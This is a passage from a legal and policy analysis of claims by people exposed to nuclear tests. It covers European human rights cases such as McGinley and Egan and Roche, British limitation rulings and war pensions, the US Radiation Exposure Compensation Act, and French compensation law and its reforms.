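In *McGinley and Egan v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Commission of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of Article 6 and, by 23 votes to 3, a violation of Article 8. It thought the men had no feasible way to get the island's radiation measurements, because ministers could have withheld them on national security grounds.

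Before the Court's hearing, the government produced those measurements, and the men conceded that these would not have helped their pension claims. They argued instead that the state must hold other documents, such as the files of the officer who monitored radiation around the island. The Court called this "no more than speculation". It was also not convinced that any notes of the men's treatment still existed in 1966, when Britain accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

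The European Court of Human Rights relied mainly on Rule 6 of the pension tribunal's procedure. Under this rule, a claimant had six weeks from receiving a government department's case to ask the tribunal's president to order the department to disclose a document. Neither man had tried this or explained why not. The government said that the men would not have needed to name a particular file and that there was no security reason to withhold radiation measurements. The Court accepted this and found, by six votes to three, no violation of Article 6.

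### A right to find out

The Court was more sympathetic to the men on Article 8. It accepted that not knowing whether radiation had harmed them had caused them real distress, and that the measurements might have reassured them. It held that a government that engages in hazardous activities with possible hidden effects on health must provide an "effective and accessible procedure" for the people involved to seek all relevant information.

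This duty avoids the difficulty that defeated the claim in L.C.B. A veteran needs to show only that he took part in something that might have harmed him and that the state has given him no proper way to find out whether it did. He does not need to prove that he received a dangerous dose or that radiation made him ill. The duty is also fairly easy for the state to meet, since it requires giving people access to information.

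But the Court held that Rule 6 satisfied the duty, and by five votes to four it found no violation of Article 8 either. Judge Pekkanen, who had agreed with the majority on Article 6, pointed out that only someone appealing over a pension could use the rule, and only for six weeks. The men wanted to know about their own health whether or not they had a pension claim, and the majority had recognised this interest.

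The other three dissenters, judges De Meyer, Valticos and Morenilla, thought Britain had violated both articles. They noted that the medical records the government produced for McGinley contained nothing from 30 December 1957 to 15 September 1958, and Egan's contained nothing from 8 March to 30 November 1958. Both gaps covered the explosion of 28 April. The judges wrote that the military had been grossly negligent if it had never gathered the information, and that it was worse if somebody had hidden or destroyed it. They thought the men had a right to know what might happen to them "without having to ask".

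The majority had a reasonable point on Article 6. The men could easily have asked the tribunal for the records, and a refusal would have made their case much stronger. Pekkanen had the better argument on Article 8, because people should not have to start a legal dispute to learn what their government exposed them to.

McGinley and Egan asked the Court to reopen the case, but it refused in January 2000. BBC News' *Nuclear test veterans lose legal battle* (2000) quotes Egan as saying, "They have turned us down again, but to me they are guilty". The Court rarely revises a judgment. Irish Legal News' *ECtHR* reports that the Court later cited this refusal when it turned down a similar request from Ireland, saying that such requests call for "strict scrutiny". The new facts must be capable of decisively influencing the outcome, and the request must come within six months.

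### Roche tries the procedure

The European Court of Human Rights' *Roche v. the United Kingdom* (2005) describes how Thomas Roche tested whether Rule 6 worked. He had also served in the Royal Engineers, and in 1963 he took part in tests of mustard gas and nerve gas at Porton Down, the military's chemical research centre. He later developed high blood pressure and breathing problems, which he blamed on the gas tests and on radiation at Christmas Island.

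Roche began looking for his records in 1987. Two years later, after he went on hunger strike outside Porton Down, scientists there sent his doctor a confidential letter about the tests. The letter, which Roche did not see until 1994, left out the mustard gas and gave some inaccurate blood results. He received his first original documents in December 1997, after meeting a minister.

After the 1998 judgment, he felt he had to appeal to the pension tribunal to use Rule 6. The tribunal's president ordered disclosure in February 2001. The ministry then released documents five times, the last in April 2005, and even then disclosure was incomplete. The tribunal called his difficulties "disquieting".

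In October 2005 the Court held that Britain had violated Article 8. It said a person in Roche's position should not have to litigate to obtain such information. It distinguished McGinley and Egan because those applicants had looked for documents only to support their pension claims, whereas Roche had been asking for years for his own sake.

This distinction is rather weak, because both men had worried about their health as well as their pensions, as the Court accepted in 1998. The more convincing explanation is that in 1998 the judges had only the government's assurance that Rule 6 would work, and by 2005 they had seen it fail. *Roche* largely vindicated Pekkanen's dissent, though the Court did not say that its earlier decision was wrong.

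It also helped Roche that many records of his tests turned out to have survived past 1966, so the government could not rely on the cut-off. But he lost his separate complaint that he could not sue the ministry. A 1947 law barred servicemen from suing the state over injuries suffered in service before 1987 and gave them a no-fault pension instead. The Court held that he therefore had no legal claim to which the right to a fair hearing could apply.

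### The Supreme Court's 2012 ruling

More than 1,000 veterans and relatives nevertheless sued the Ministry of Defence for damages in England, starting in 2004, alleging that it had negligently exposed the men to radiation. The ministry replied that they had sued too late. Under the Limitation Act 1980, a person normally has three years to sue over an injury from when he first knew that it was significant and attributable to what the defendant had done.

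A High Court judge let ten test cases go ahead in 2009. The Court of Appeal stopped nine of them a year later, and on 14 March 2012 the Supreme Court upheld that decision by four votes to three. The judges disagreed about what it means to "know" the cause of an illness that scientists cannot explain.

The majority held that a claimant had knowledge once he reasonably believed that radiation had caused his illness and was confident enough to start looking into a claim. Many veterans had believed this for decades. Lord Wilson added that a man who has already started a lawsuit cannot say that he does not yet know what it is about. The minority thought that a belief without supporting evidence is not knowledge. They thought the veterans first had such evidence in 2007, when scientists in New Zealand reported that sailors who had watched British tests had more damaged chromosomes than similar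 men who had not.

The majority's rule is workable. If time started only when good evidence appeared, a claimant with a weak case could wait indefinitely, and witnesses would die in the meantime. But the rule is harsh on people whose illness has a disputed cause. A veteran who sued in 1985 would almost certainly have lost for lack of evidence, but by the time the evidence appeared it was too late to sue. The Commission had been more lenient with L.C.B. It counted her six months from December 1992, when she learned of a survey linking such illnesses to the tests, even though her hospital had noted her father's exposure in about 1970.

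Judges can allow a late claim if that would be fair. The majority declined, mainly because they thought the veterans had no real prospect of proving causation. The dissenting judges also recognised how difficult that would be. The New Zealand study suggested that some men had received more radiation than the ministry admitted, but it did not show that the radiation had caused anyone's cancer.

### What health studies have found

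The largest studies compare test participants with servicemen who did not take part. The first, which Britain's National Radiological Protection Board published in 1988, covered about 22,000 participants. They lived as long as the other men and had about the same overall risk of cancer, but they had more leukaemia and multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The government then began awarding war pensions for those two diseases.

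In 1993, with nearly twice as many deaths to analyse, the researchers concluded that the excess was probably due to chance, though they could not completely rule out a real effect. L.C.B. objected that they were explaining away the result by saying the comparison group had unusually little leukaemia. She had a point, since a comparison group is meant to show what rate to expect. But leukaemia is rare enough that the group could have had few cases by chance, and checking against national rates is a sensible precaution.

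A follow-up published in 2022, tracking the men until 2017, made chance a less convincing explanation. Overall death rates were only about 2 per cent higher among participants, but deaths from leukaemia, excluding a type that scientists do not generally link to radiation, were more than a third higher. If the tests caused all the excess, they would account for over a quarter of such deaths among participants. That would be a real harm, but the share would be too small for any one family to win damages.

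The evidence about children is more limited. In 1992 the British Nuclear Tests Veterans' Association surveyed 1,454 veterans, and one in five reported children with illnesses or defects that could be genetic. Parents of sick children may have been more likely to reply, and many such conditions are common anyway, so the survey cannot show that the tests caused them. A study led from Brunel University London and published in 2022 compared the DNA of 30 veterans' families with that of 30 other military families, and did not find significantly more new mutations in the veterans' children. This supports the Court's doubts in *L.C.B.*, although a study of 30 veterans' families could miss damage that affected only the few men with high doses.

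In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called it a fact that the men had suffered cancers and other illnesses "way above the rate to be expected" and that health problems had passed down the generations (Burnham, 2026, *PM statement on Nuclear Test Veterans*). The large studies contradict the first claim for cancer as a whole, and no study has established that health problems passed to later generations.

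### The search for the medical records

The dispute over what the state recorded has moved in the veterans' favour. For years ministers denied that anyone had collected medical data from men at the tests. In 2022 journalists began finding papers about blood samples, and in 2024 veterans began legal action to obtain their results. The Ministry of Defence published the findings of a two-year review of its records in July 2026. *Ministry of Defence (MoD) finally admits 'extensive' human radiation experiments* (Boniface, 2026) reports that the ministry accepted that the denials had been false and that the monitoring had been "extensive", but said it could not find the results. The headline claims more than the article's details support, since taking blood to check men's health does not show that they were exposed to radiation as an experiment.

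Three weeks later, Boniface (2026) reported in *Nuclear test veterans' medical records were gathered by secret government lab* that scientists at Porton Down had collected up to 50,000 paper files, which are now stored in a climate-controlled warehouse. The review had not examined these files, and a cross-party group of MPs asked the defence secretary to do so.

Tobias Ellwood, a former veterans minister, then accused the ministry of "an absolute cover-up". He said that some of what he had told Parliament, based on the ministry's briefings, was "a complete lie". *Ministry of Defence withheld information about nuclear test veterans' records, ex-minister claims* (Wilson, 2026) reports a spokesperson's reply that the ministry had searched its records extensively and published everything it found. Ellwood's account is good evidence that officials misinformed ministers, but weaker evidence that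 they did so on purpose, because poor record-keeping could have had the same result.

These disclosures cast doubt on part of the 1998 judgment. The Court had said that Britain would violate the right to a fair hearing if it falsely denied having documents that would have helped the men, but it dismissed the existence of further exposure records as speculation. The military apparently gathered far more medical data than ministers admitted. Showing that the Court reached the wrong result, however, would require finding records about McGinley or Egan that the state still held when they appealed over their pensions. A veteran who wants his records today has a better claim under *Roche*, because he can complain that the state has no effective procedure for finding them.

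The government announced an independent panel on 24 November 2026, after a campaign that began four decades earlier, according to ABC News' *UK nuclear test veterans win 40-year battle for inquiry* (2026). Bishop James Jones will chair it. He led a similar panel on the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, a football stadium crush that killed 97 Liverpool supporters and that police wrongly blamed on the crowd. The inquiry will cover veterans and their families, according to The Straits Times' *UK government launches probe into decades-long nuclear tests* (2026).

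The panel is meant to be faster and less adversarial than a court case. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Nuclear test veterans and their families have waited too long* (2026), it aims to deliver an interim report by October 2027, the 75th anniversary of Britain's first test. A senior minister outside the Ministry of Defence will sponsor the panel. As a non-statutory inquiry, it cannot force witnesses to appear. However, a bill now before Parliament would oblige officials to be candid with it, and Burnham has told the government to act as if that duty already applied.

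The panel can do more for veterans if the blood results still exist. Heavy exposure to radiation quickly lowers the number of white blood cells, so a series of samples from before and after an explosion could show whether a man had received a large dose, though it would reveal little about a small one. If the results are gone, the panel may still be able to find out who lost or destroyed them.

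## Compensation laws for people exposed to nuclear tests

A legislature can spare sick people from having to prove that radiation caused their illness. It can compensate anyone who was in a certain place at a certain time and later developed a listed disease, whether or not radiation caused it. The United States passed such a law in 1990. France passed one in 2010, with an exception that at first disqualified nearly everybody. Britain has no special law for its test veterans, who claim through the ordinary war pension scheme.

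A presumption of causation compensates families whose relatives died of cancers caused by radiation, but also those whose relatives' cancers had other causes. In the earlier example of 10,000 people who each receive 100 millisieverts, a court would award nothing to the 50 families whose relatives the radiation killed, whereas a presumption would compensate all 2,050 families who lose someone to cancer. In theory, a state could instead pay every family 2.4 per cent of full damages, so that the total equalled full damages for the 50 radiation deaths. British nuclear employers run a somewhat similar scheme for their workers, with reduced payments where the probability of causation is between 20 and 50 per cent. But this requires a dose for each person, and most people exposed to the tests never had theirs measured.

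### The American law of 1990

People living downwind of the Nevada Test Site first sued the government. In 1984 a federal judge in Utah ruled for ten of the 24 claimants whose cases were chosen as test cases. An appeals court overturned the decision three years later because the law shields the government from lawsuits over policy choices, such as how to run a nuclear test programme. According to the US Department of Justice's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*, Congress passed the Act (RECA) in response to failed lawsuits like these.

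*The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) sets out the current rules. A "downwinder" must have spent at least a year in a listed area between January 1951 and November 1962, or all of July 1962, and must later have developed one of 19 cancers. Leukaemia must have begun at least two years after the first exposure to fallout, and the other cancers at least five years after. A woman who lived in Utah from 1955 to 1957 and developed breast cancer in 1990 therefore needs only proof of residence and her medical records. The Justice Department told the journalist Silversmith that the law "does not require claimants to prove causation".

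The law also covers uranium workers and people who took part in atmospheric tests. Miners normally qualify after one year's work, but those who worked for less can qualify with a high measured exposure to radon. If the Department does not decide a complete application within twelve months, the claimant wins automatically.

RECA was always temporary, and it closed to new claims in June 2024 because Congress had not renewed it. Congress revived it in July 2025 in a large tax and spending law. Downwinders now receive $100,000 instead of $50,000, and test participants $100,000 instead of up to $75,000, according to a clinic's guide, *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*. The payments do not rise with inflation, and the new amount for downwinders is worth less than the original $50,000 was in 1990, which equals about $120,000 in 2025 dollars.

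Congress also extended the downwind area to all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico. This made people who lived near the first atomic explosion, in New Mexico in July 1945, eligible eighty years later. A new category covers people who spent two years near certain sites with Manhattan Project waste and developed a listed cancer. They receive at least $50,000, and survivors of those who have died receive $25,000.

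By 24 August 2026 the Department had approved 51,994 claims, worth $3.4 billion, and denied 14,522, an approval rate of 78 per cent. Another 41,152 claims were awaiting a decision. Among claims made before the revival, the Department approved 83.7 per cent of those from downwinders but 59 per cent of those from test participants, according to the US Department of Justice's *Awards to Date 10/22/2025* (2025). Participants presumably find it harder to document a posting in the 1950s than downwinders do to document an address.

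The US Department of Justice's *Awards to Date 04/20/2026* (2026) shows 3,432 approvals and one denial for claims under the 2025 law. But 22,458 claims were still pending, and officials had probably decided the clearest ones first, so the final approval rate may be lower.

New claims must arrive by 31 December 2027. Stone (2025) objects that such deadlines leave survivors repeatedly unsure whether Congress will renew the programme. The deadline also makes little medical sense, because many cancers appear later in life than it allows for. Somebody born in Utah in 1960 will turn 67 in 2027 and could not claim for a cancer diagnosed in 2029.

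### The Morin law and its exception

The French law of January 2010, named after Hervé Morin, then the defence minister, covers the 17 tests in the Algerian Sahara and those in Polynesia. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères* (Buffet, 2026), a report for the French Senate, lists the law's original conditions. Claimants needed a disease on an official list, which has grown from 18 to 23 entries, and had to have lived or stayed in a listed place between certain dates. A committee called CIVEN examines the claims. At first it only advised the defence minister, whose ministry had helped to run the tests. The government later made it independent by a decree, reported in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Indemnisation des victimes des essais nucléaires* (2014).

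If a claimant met the conditions, the law presumed that the tests had caused the disease, unless the risk attributable to the tests was "negligible" given the disease and the exposure. CIVEN used software to estimate the probability of causation. It treated any probability below 1 per cent as negligible, as Senator Aline Archimbaud explained to Sartre (2016) in *Controversy over new compensation criteria for Polynesian victims of French nuclear tests*.

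Most claimants could not meet the 1 per cent threshold, though it was far below the 50 per cent that a court would usually require. On the standard assumption about radiation risk, the probability of causation for an average fatal cancer reaches 1 per cent at a dose of roughly 40 millisieverts. The required dose is lower for some cancers and for people exposed as children, but most Polynesians' estimated doses were a few millisieverts or less. Between 2010 and 2017 CIVEN accepted 31 of 1,216 claims, under 3 per cent. In 2013 parliament extended the law to the whole of French Polynesia, but this made little difference because most people who now met the location requirement still fell below 1 per cent in the software's calculation.

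In July 2016 the government announced that it would cut the threshold to 0.3 per cent, or about 12 millisieverts on the same rough assumption. Jean-Luc Sans, who represented about 1,000 former servicemen, told Sartre that 60 per cent of their cases might have succeeded under that rule. Polynesian associations dismissed the change as a minor adjustment.

### From "negligible risk" to one millisievert

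Parliament abolished the exception in February 2017. The Conseil d'État then advised that CIVEN could refuse an eligible claimant only by showing that something other than radiation was the sole cause of the disease. Doctors can almost never show this, so the presumption became nearly impossible to rebut. Five of CIVEN's eight members resigned, and according to a bill in the Assemblée nationale, the system came to a standstill.

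In May 2018 a reconstituted CIVEN adopted a new rule, under which it refuses a claim if it finds that the person's dose from the nuclear tests stayed below one millisievert a year. Parliament wrote the rule into law for 2019 through an amendment defended by the Polynesian senator Lana Tetuanui. Acceptances rose sharply. *Essais nucléaires français* (Roy-Geffroy, Peer and colleagues, 2025), a study by CIVEN staff, found that between May 2018 and March 2023 the committee recognised 385 of the 693 people who met the conditions of disease, place and time. In 2024 it recognised 169 people, or 41 per cent of those who met the conditions, according to CIVEN's *Rapport d'activité 2024* (2025). People also became more willing to apply. CIVEN received 564 new claims in 2023, up 72 per cent in a year, according to figures given at a hearing of its leaders in the Assemblée nationale.

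Buffet counts 1,538 successful claims by the end of 2025, for which France had paid €107.6 million. The same report lists only 945 acceptances from 2018 to 2024, which would leave more than 550 for 2025 alone. That many is implausible, and the amount paid fits the larger total, so the smaller figure probably leaves out some claims.

The main objection to the new threshold is that it has no medical meaning. It comes from the annual dose limit for the public, and France's nuclear safety authority says nobody can reconstruct doses precisely enough to tell whether a person was slightly above or below it. Two neighbours on one island can therefore get different decisions. CIVEN also relies on dose tables from the Atomic Energy Commission, which helped carry out the tests. Critics say these tables underestimate what people took in from rainwater tanks by a factor of two to five.

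The threshold excludes people whose cancers almost certainly had another cause, but most of the people who qualified also had cancers that almost certainly had another cause. For an average fatal cancer, the probability that radiation caused it is about one in 4,000 after a dose of one millisievert and one in 5,000 after 0.8 millisieverts. A state that compensates someone exposed to one millisievert therefore has no good scientific reason to refuse someone exposed to 0.8.

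### The reform of 2026

The bill that parliament approved on 1 December 2026 abolishes the dose test. The Assembly's vote was final, so the text should be the one the Senate passed in May, which appears in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à reconnaître les victimes* (2026). A person who meets the conditions gets an "irrebuttable" presumption of exposure, which CIVEN cannot overturn with any evidence. Relatives can claim for their own losses, as relatives of asbestos victims already can in France. People whose claims were rejected under the old rules have six years to apply again, and CIVEN thinks 1,056 of them might now succeed.

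The bill is stricter about presence than the old law. For the period of atmospheric testing, it requires claimants to have spent at least six months in Polynesia. From 1975, it counts only the two test atolls and certain monitored zones, whereas the old law covered the whole territory until 1998. Read literally, the bill would exclude a soldier who spent four months on Mururoa in 1970, during atmospheric testing, but include one who spent four months there in 1980. The Senate added the six-month rule to target the payments better and probably did not intend this result.

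In November the government turned against removing the millisievert test. The Polynesian deputy Sanquer complained about this in *Indemnisation des victimes des essais nucléaires*, and LCP reported that the bill's two rapporteurs called it a complete reversal. Cost was probably a large part of the reason. Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie* (2026) gives an estimate of €2.3 billion over 10 to 20 years, more than twenty times what France had paid since 2010.

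That estimate is plausible if most eligible people apply. Polynesia's social security fund has counted between 13,000 and 15,000 people with a listed disease since 1985. Buffet assumes each case would require about €70,000 for the victim, €35,000 for relatives and €70,000 to reimburse the fund for medical care, so 13,000 cases would cost almost €2.3 billion. If the thyroid research is roughly right, the tests caused only a small share of these illnesses, so most of the money will go to people whose illnesses had other causes.

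The Conseil d'État accepted this in January 2026. It reasoned that only the state could carry out nuclear tests, so parliament has wide freedom to decide how to compensate people for the risk. On this view, the state pays people because it put them at risk and they later developed an illness consistent with that risk. This is easier to defend than claiming that the tests caused every listed cancer, but it doesn't explain why people who faced the same risk and stayed healthy should get nothing.

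### British war pensions

A British veteran who served before April 2005 can claim a war pension at any time without showing that anyone was at fault. Like McGinley and Egan, he needs only reliable evidence that raises a reasonable doubt about the cause. If the official records omit an important fact, he can prove it with other reliable evidence, under a rule quoted in the National Archives' *Setter, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State for Defence*.

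An even more generous rule requires the ministry to disprove the connection, but it applies only to claims made within seven years of leaving the forces. Most cancers caused by radiation take longer than that to appear.

In practice the standard has often been hard to meet. Chatham House's *The long ‘fight for justice’ of Britain’s nuclear test veterans* (2025) describes how officials refused a pension to a test veteran's widow in 1990 because they thought smoking was more likely to have caused his cancer. This reasoning did not quite follow the standard, since a less likely cause can still leave a reasonable doubt. vLex's *DH CAF 3217 2013* summarises an appeal in which a higher tribunal corrected a lower one for deciding what was probable instead of asking what was possible.

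In a 200-page decision in 2016, a tribunal dismissed the appeals of a group of test veterans and their families, except for one man's claim for cataracts (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2016). Ten years later, newspapers published a leaked 2014 government review, which found that radiation readings on Christmas Island rose to as much as seven times the normal level after a test. *What secret report reveals about British nuclear weapons tests* (University of Liverpool, 2026) argues that this is more than enough for a reasonable doubt.

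The tribunal should have seen the review, but the doses it implies may be small. If the normal level was two millisieverts a year and radiation stayed at seven times that for a month, a man would have received about one extra millisievert. Under the French rule of 2019, that could be enough for compensation. In Britain, he would still have to argue that such a dose could have caused his disease.

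This is the main reason veterans want their own scheme. An American serviceman who took part in the 1962 US tests at Christmas Island and later had colon cancer receives $100,000 with no inquiry into his dose, while a British serviceman who was there in 1958 has to argue over the evidence. War pensions also don't cover illnesses in veterans' children. In *Compensation for UK Nuclear Test Veterans*, the campaign group LABRATS objects that Britain has no dedicated scheme. Ministers reply that test veterans have the same right to a pension as anyone else, and Sandher-Jones repeated this to Parliament in May (*Veterans*, 2026).

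Coaker (2025), in *Veterans*, told the House of Lords that the pension computer system cannot identify test veterans. Nobody can therefore say how often their pension claims succeed, and the government is defending the scheme without knowing how well it works for them.

### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Who can claim | What the claim depends on | Who bears the doubt about cause | Success rate |
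|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2010–2017 | Residents, workers and servicemen, or their heirs | Listed disease, presence, and a risk above "negligible" | Mostly the claimant | Under 3% |
| France, 2018–2026 | The same | Listed disease, presence, and no finding of a dose below 1 millisievert a year | The state, using its own dose estimates | 41% of those meeting the other conditions (2024) |
| France, 2026 reform | The same, plus relatives for their own losses | Listed disease and presence, usually for six months | The state | No decisions yet |
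| United States | Residents, test participants and uranium workers, or their survivors | Listed disease, and presence or work | The state | 78% of decided claims |
| United Kingdom | Former members of the armed forces, or surviving spouses | Reliable evidence that raises a reasonable doubt | The claimant at first, then the state | Unknown |

The success rates are not directly comparable, because people who can see that they do not qualify may never apply. The best comparison is within France over time, since the diseases and islands covered stayed much the same. The success rate there rose from under 3 per cent to around 40 per cent, mainly because the state changed how much doubt it would accept, with better medical evidence playing little part.

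All of these schemes still exclude some people. The French reform covers children whose mothers were in Polynesia while pregnant, but neither it nor the American law would help someone like L.C.B., whose father was exposed years before she was conceived.

### Why the laws passed

Lawsuits clearly helped in the United States, where Congress passed a compensation law three years after the downwinders lost on appeal. The trial judge had found the government negligent, which gave the claimants a strong moral case despite their loss. More than 1,000 British veterans and relatives also sued, but no compensation law followed their defeat in 2012. Legislators can see from a failed lawsuit that the courts offer no remedy and still choose not to provide one.

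The release of documents also had some effect. A member of an Assemblée nationale committee recalled that in the mid-2000s, a few years before the Morin law, the French state began to admit that the tests had been dirtier than it had said. The 2021 investigation by Philippe and Statius preceded the inquiry that led to the 2026 reform. The British disclosures since 2022, however, have so far led to a panel of inquiry but no payments.

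The evidence that organised veterans and residents had influence is more direct. According to campaigners at the Observatoire des armements (2009), members of every political group in parliament had drafted a joint bill before the French government adopted its own. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that Morin then extended the dates for the Sahara from 1961 to 1967 and enlarged the area in Polynesia in response to veterans' associations. The government gave the associations much of what they wanted on places and dates, while the "negligible risk" exception kept the cost down.

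Electoral politics explains some details of these laws better than it explains why they passed. François Hollande promised faster compensation when he ran for president in 2012, but the exception survived until 2017. In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri pushed for the 2025 revival, and 21 of the 40 postcodes in the new waste category are in his state. The other 19 are in Alaska, Kentucky and Tennessee, which, like Missouri, had two Republican senators. Washington, a Democratic state with far more radioactive waste at Hanford, got none. Party politics does not fully explain who benefited, though, because New Mexico has Democratic senators and its downwinders also gained.

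The most convincing explanation is a combination of organisation and geography. Downwinders and Polynesians live in places that elect their own legislators, who can make compensation a condition of their support or at least keep raising it. British test veterans are scattered across the country, and ministers can point to an existing pension scheme. A comparison of three countries cannot rule out other causes.

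### Payment after the harm

Congress passed RECA 28 years after the last atmospheric test in Nevada, and France passed the Morin law 14 years after its last nuclear test. Both laws compensate people who are already ill, or their families. The American government also funds eight clinics that screen people for cancer, which may catch the disease early. But nobody can use either law to stop a test or to demand better precautions before one.

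Compensation payments are probably too small to make a government more careful. In 36 years, RECA has awarded less than the United States now spends on its nuclear forces in a month. A government planning a test can also expect its successors to pay.

Legislators could also write these lists of places, dates and diseases only because the tests were over and researchers had studied their effects. If Bordes or Temeharo had developed a listed cancer after 2010, the Morin law would have allowed them to claim compensation. But in 1995 they had asked for an independent safety check before France carried out the tests, which the law could not have given them.

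## Why the claims failed, compared case by case

Courts and human rights bodies rejected the nuclear claims on seven main grounds. Most decisions mention more than one, so the table separates the grounds that decided each case from those that the judges rejected, left open or mentioned in passing. The difference matters to later complainants because a court usually has to explain why it departs from the reasoning that decided an earlier case, but can ignore a passing remark.

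| Ground | Cases it decided, wholly or partly | Cases where it came up without deciding the result |
|---|---|---|
| Untried remedies | *E.H.P.*; *McGinley and Egan* (unused disclosure procedure) | *E.W.* and *Bordes* (left open); *L.C.B.* (objection rejected) |
| No personal or imminent threat | *E.W.*; *Tauira*; *Bordes*; *Aalbersberg*; Luxembourg court, 1995; Dutch Supreme Court, 2001 | *L.C.B.* (postponed to the merits) |
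| Disputed science | *Tauira* and *Bordes*, on the atoll breaking up; German collider case (no coherent theory of danger) | *E.H.P.* (how dangerous the waste was); *L.C.B.* (height of the explosion) |
| Unproved cause | *L.C.B.*; *Operation Dismantle* | British veterans' lawsuit, 2012 (a reason not to allow late claims) |
| Events too old | Part of *L.C.B.*; British veterans' lawsuit, 2012 | *McGinley and Egan* (applicants accepted the limit) |
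| Another actor's choice | *Operation Dismantle*; German missile case, 1983 (additional ground) | German collider case (left open) |
| Deference on policy | Conseil d'État, 1995; German missile case, 1983; Dutch Supreme Court, 2001 | *E.W.* (a remark); *Aalbersberg* (government's argument, unanswered); *Operation Dismantle* (rejected) |

The lack of a personal or imminent threat ended four of the main international complaints, more than any other ground. In *Bordes*, France also argued that Article 6 covers only a real and immediate threat with some degree of certainty, and that the complainants had skipped remedies in France. The UN Human Rights Committee said it did not need to address these objections because the complaint had already failed on the first ground, so thirty years later it is still unclear whether a complaint about nuclear tests would survive them.

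"Unproved cause" covers several problems. In *L.C.B.* nobody had established that a father's radiation dose can cause leukaemia in his child. The British veterans mostly had a different problem, because radiation certainly can cause cancer but they could not show that it had caused theirs. In *Operation Dismantle* the claim depended on an unproved prediction about what foreign governments would do. Further research might settle a question like the one in *L.C.B.*, but it will rarely show what caused a particular veteran's tumour, and laboratory research cannot test a prediction about the Soviet leadership.

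### Remarks made in passing

In *E.W.*, the UN Human Rights Committee remarked on public debate over disarmament but decided the case on victim status. In *Aalbersberg*, the Dutch government tried to treat that remark as a rule, arguing that the complaint was an attempt to hold such a debate. It noted that several of the complainants were outspoken opponents of nuclear weapons who had used national courts for the same purpose. The Committee again decided on victim status and did not respond to this argument.

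Other remarks by the Committee favoured the complainants but did not help them, because they did not commit it to anything. In *E.H.P.* it said that the waste raised "serious issues", a statement Robb reprints, and in *Bordes* it repeated the 1984 condemnation of nuclear weapons.

A passing remark in *L.C.B.* did gain legal weight. L.C.B. lost her case, but the European Court of Human Rights left open whether officials have a duty to tell parents about a danger to their child's life. In *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy*, a 2025 judgment about toxic waste near Naples, the court cited that passage among its authorities for a duty to provide information about risks, and later applicants can use it.

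### The timing trap

Suppose a five-year-old girl was living in Papeete when France resumed testing in 1995, and one of the explosions gave her a small dose of radiation. If her parents complain in 1996, the Committee will say that she is not a victim, because she is healthy and they cannot show that she is about to be harmed. If she develops cancer in 2016, she has been harmed, but now she has to prove that radiation was the cause, and she can't. Waiting for better evidence can also mean missing the deadline for suing, as British veterans discovered in 2012.

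The trap doesn't apply to people whose dose is large enough to make them ill at once, but far more people usually receive small doses. Nuclear war poses a different problem because there may be no court left afterwards to hear a claim.

A complainant can avoid the trap if the law treats exposure to a serious risk as a wrong in itself, because she can then complain once someone has measured the contamination. The Port Hope complainant tried this in 1980, and the Committee accepted that she had standing but rejected her case because she had not exhausted domestic remedies. The other way is to complain about missing information, as McGinley and Egan did.

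### The arithmetic behind it

A hypothetical example shows how a small risk to each person can still mean deaths across a large group. Suppose 100,000 people each receive 5 millisieverts, five times the usual annual limit for the public. If the added risk of fatal cancer is 5 per cent per sievert, each person's risk rises by 0.025 percentage points, or 1 in 4,000, which means 25 expected deaths across the group.

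Suppose also that 25 per cent of these people would have died of cancer anyway, a slightly higher share than in the earlier examples. The radiation raises each person's risk from 25 per cent to 25.025 per cent. The relative risk (RR) is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it, which here is 1.001. The probability of causation is then:

(RR − 1) / RR = 0.001 / 1.001 ≈ 0.1 per cent

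A civil court requires a probability of more than 50 per cent that radiation caused the cancer, which means a relative risk above 2. On the same assumptions, that would take a dose of more than 5,000 millisieverts, a thousand times the dose in the example. Anyone who received that much at once would probably die within weeks without intensive treatment, long before a cancer could develop. The required dose is lower for leukaemia, which is rare and increases more steeply with radiation, but it is still far above 5 millisieverts.

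Before anyone falls ill, each of the 100,000 people faces an added 1 in 4,000 risk of dying from cancer, which a human rights body is unlikely to call imminent. Afterwards, about 25,025 families have lost someone to cancer, and each can show only a 0.1 per cent probability that the exposure caused the death. A study of a group this size could not detect the 25 extra deaths.

A judge who rejects all 25,025 claims is right about 25,000 of them. The 50 per cent rule therefore works well for deciding individual cases, but it fails to restrain governments. A state that causes 25 deaths in this way is never held liable for any of them, whereas a state whose soldiers shoot 25 people can expect to face 25 strong claims.

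The estimate of 25 deaths assumes that risk stays proportional to dose even at 5 millisieverts, and the true number could be close to zero. The formula also counts only additional cancers. If radiation brings forward some cancers that people would have had anyway, it plays a part in more cases than the formula suggests. But that would have to multiply the result by 500 to raise it from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent.

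The duty to protect life need not depend on this formula. Regulators limit radiation doses because of the expected deaths in a population, without knowing who will die. A human rights court could likewise ask whether the state took reasonable precautions against a foreseeable risk of 25 deaths.

### Strict law, weak cases or deference?

National security can explain only some of the defeats, even though most of the claims concerned weapons. It fits the Conseil d'État's refusal to review Chirac's decision, the German missile case and part of the Dutch ruling of 2001. It does not fit *Operation Dismantle*, where the Canadian judges held that they could review defence decisions and still ruled against the coalition. Objectors also lost over the waste at Port Hope, the Kalkar reactor and the particle collider, none of which was a weapons case. In *Tauira*, the European Commission of Human Rights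 said it could not judge whether France needed the tests, but that it could judge whether they affected the applicants' rights.

Judges may also have deferred to governments without admitting it. The reasoning in *E.W.* and *Bordes* is too thin to rule this out. But if deference were the main cause, we would expect civilian claims to have done clearly better than military ones. Instead, the two cases about British test veterans got further than the civilian case about Port Hope.

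Weak evidence and poor preparation best explain *Tauira* and the collider case. They also help explain *McGinley and Egan*, where neither man used the disclosure procedure, and *Aalbersberg*, where the complainants waited years to complain about a supposedly imminent danger. But L.C.B. had expert reports and official documents going back to the 1940s, and the Court called the evidence from both sides "voluminous". The coalition in *Operation Dismantle* never got to present its evidence, and the Committee in *E.W.* did not discuss the individual statements the lawyer had offered. Even good preparation could not have produced proof of a dangerous dose in Papeete if nobody there had received one.

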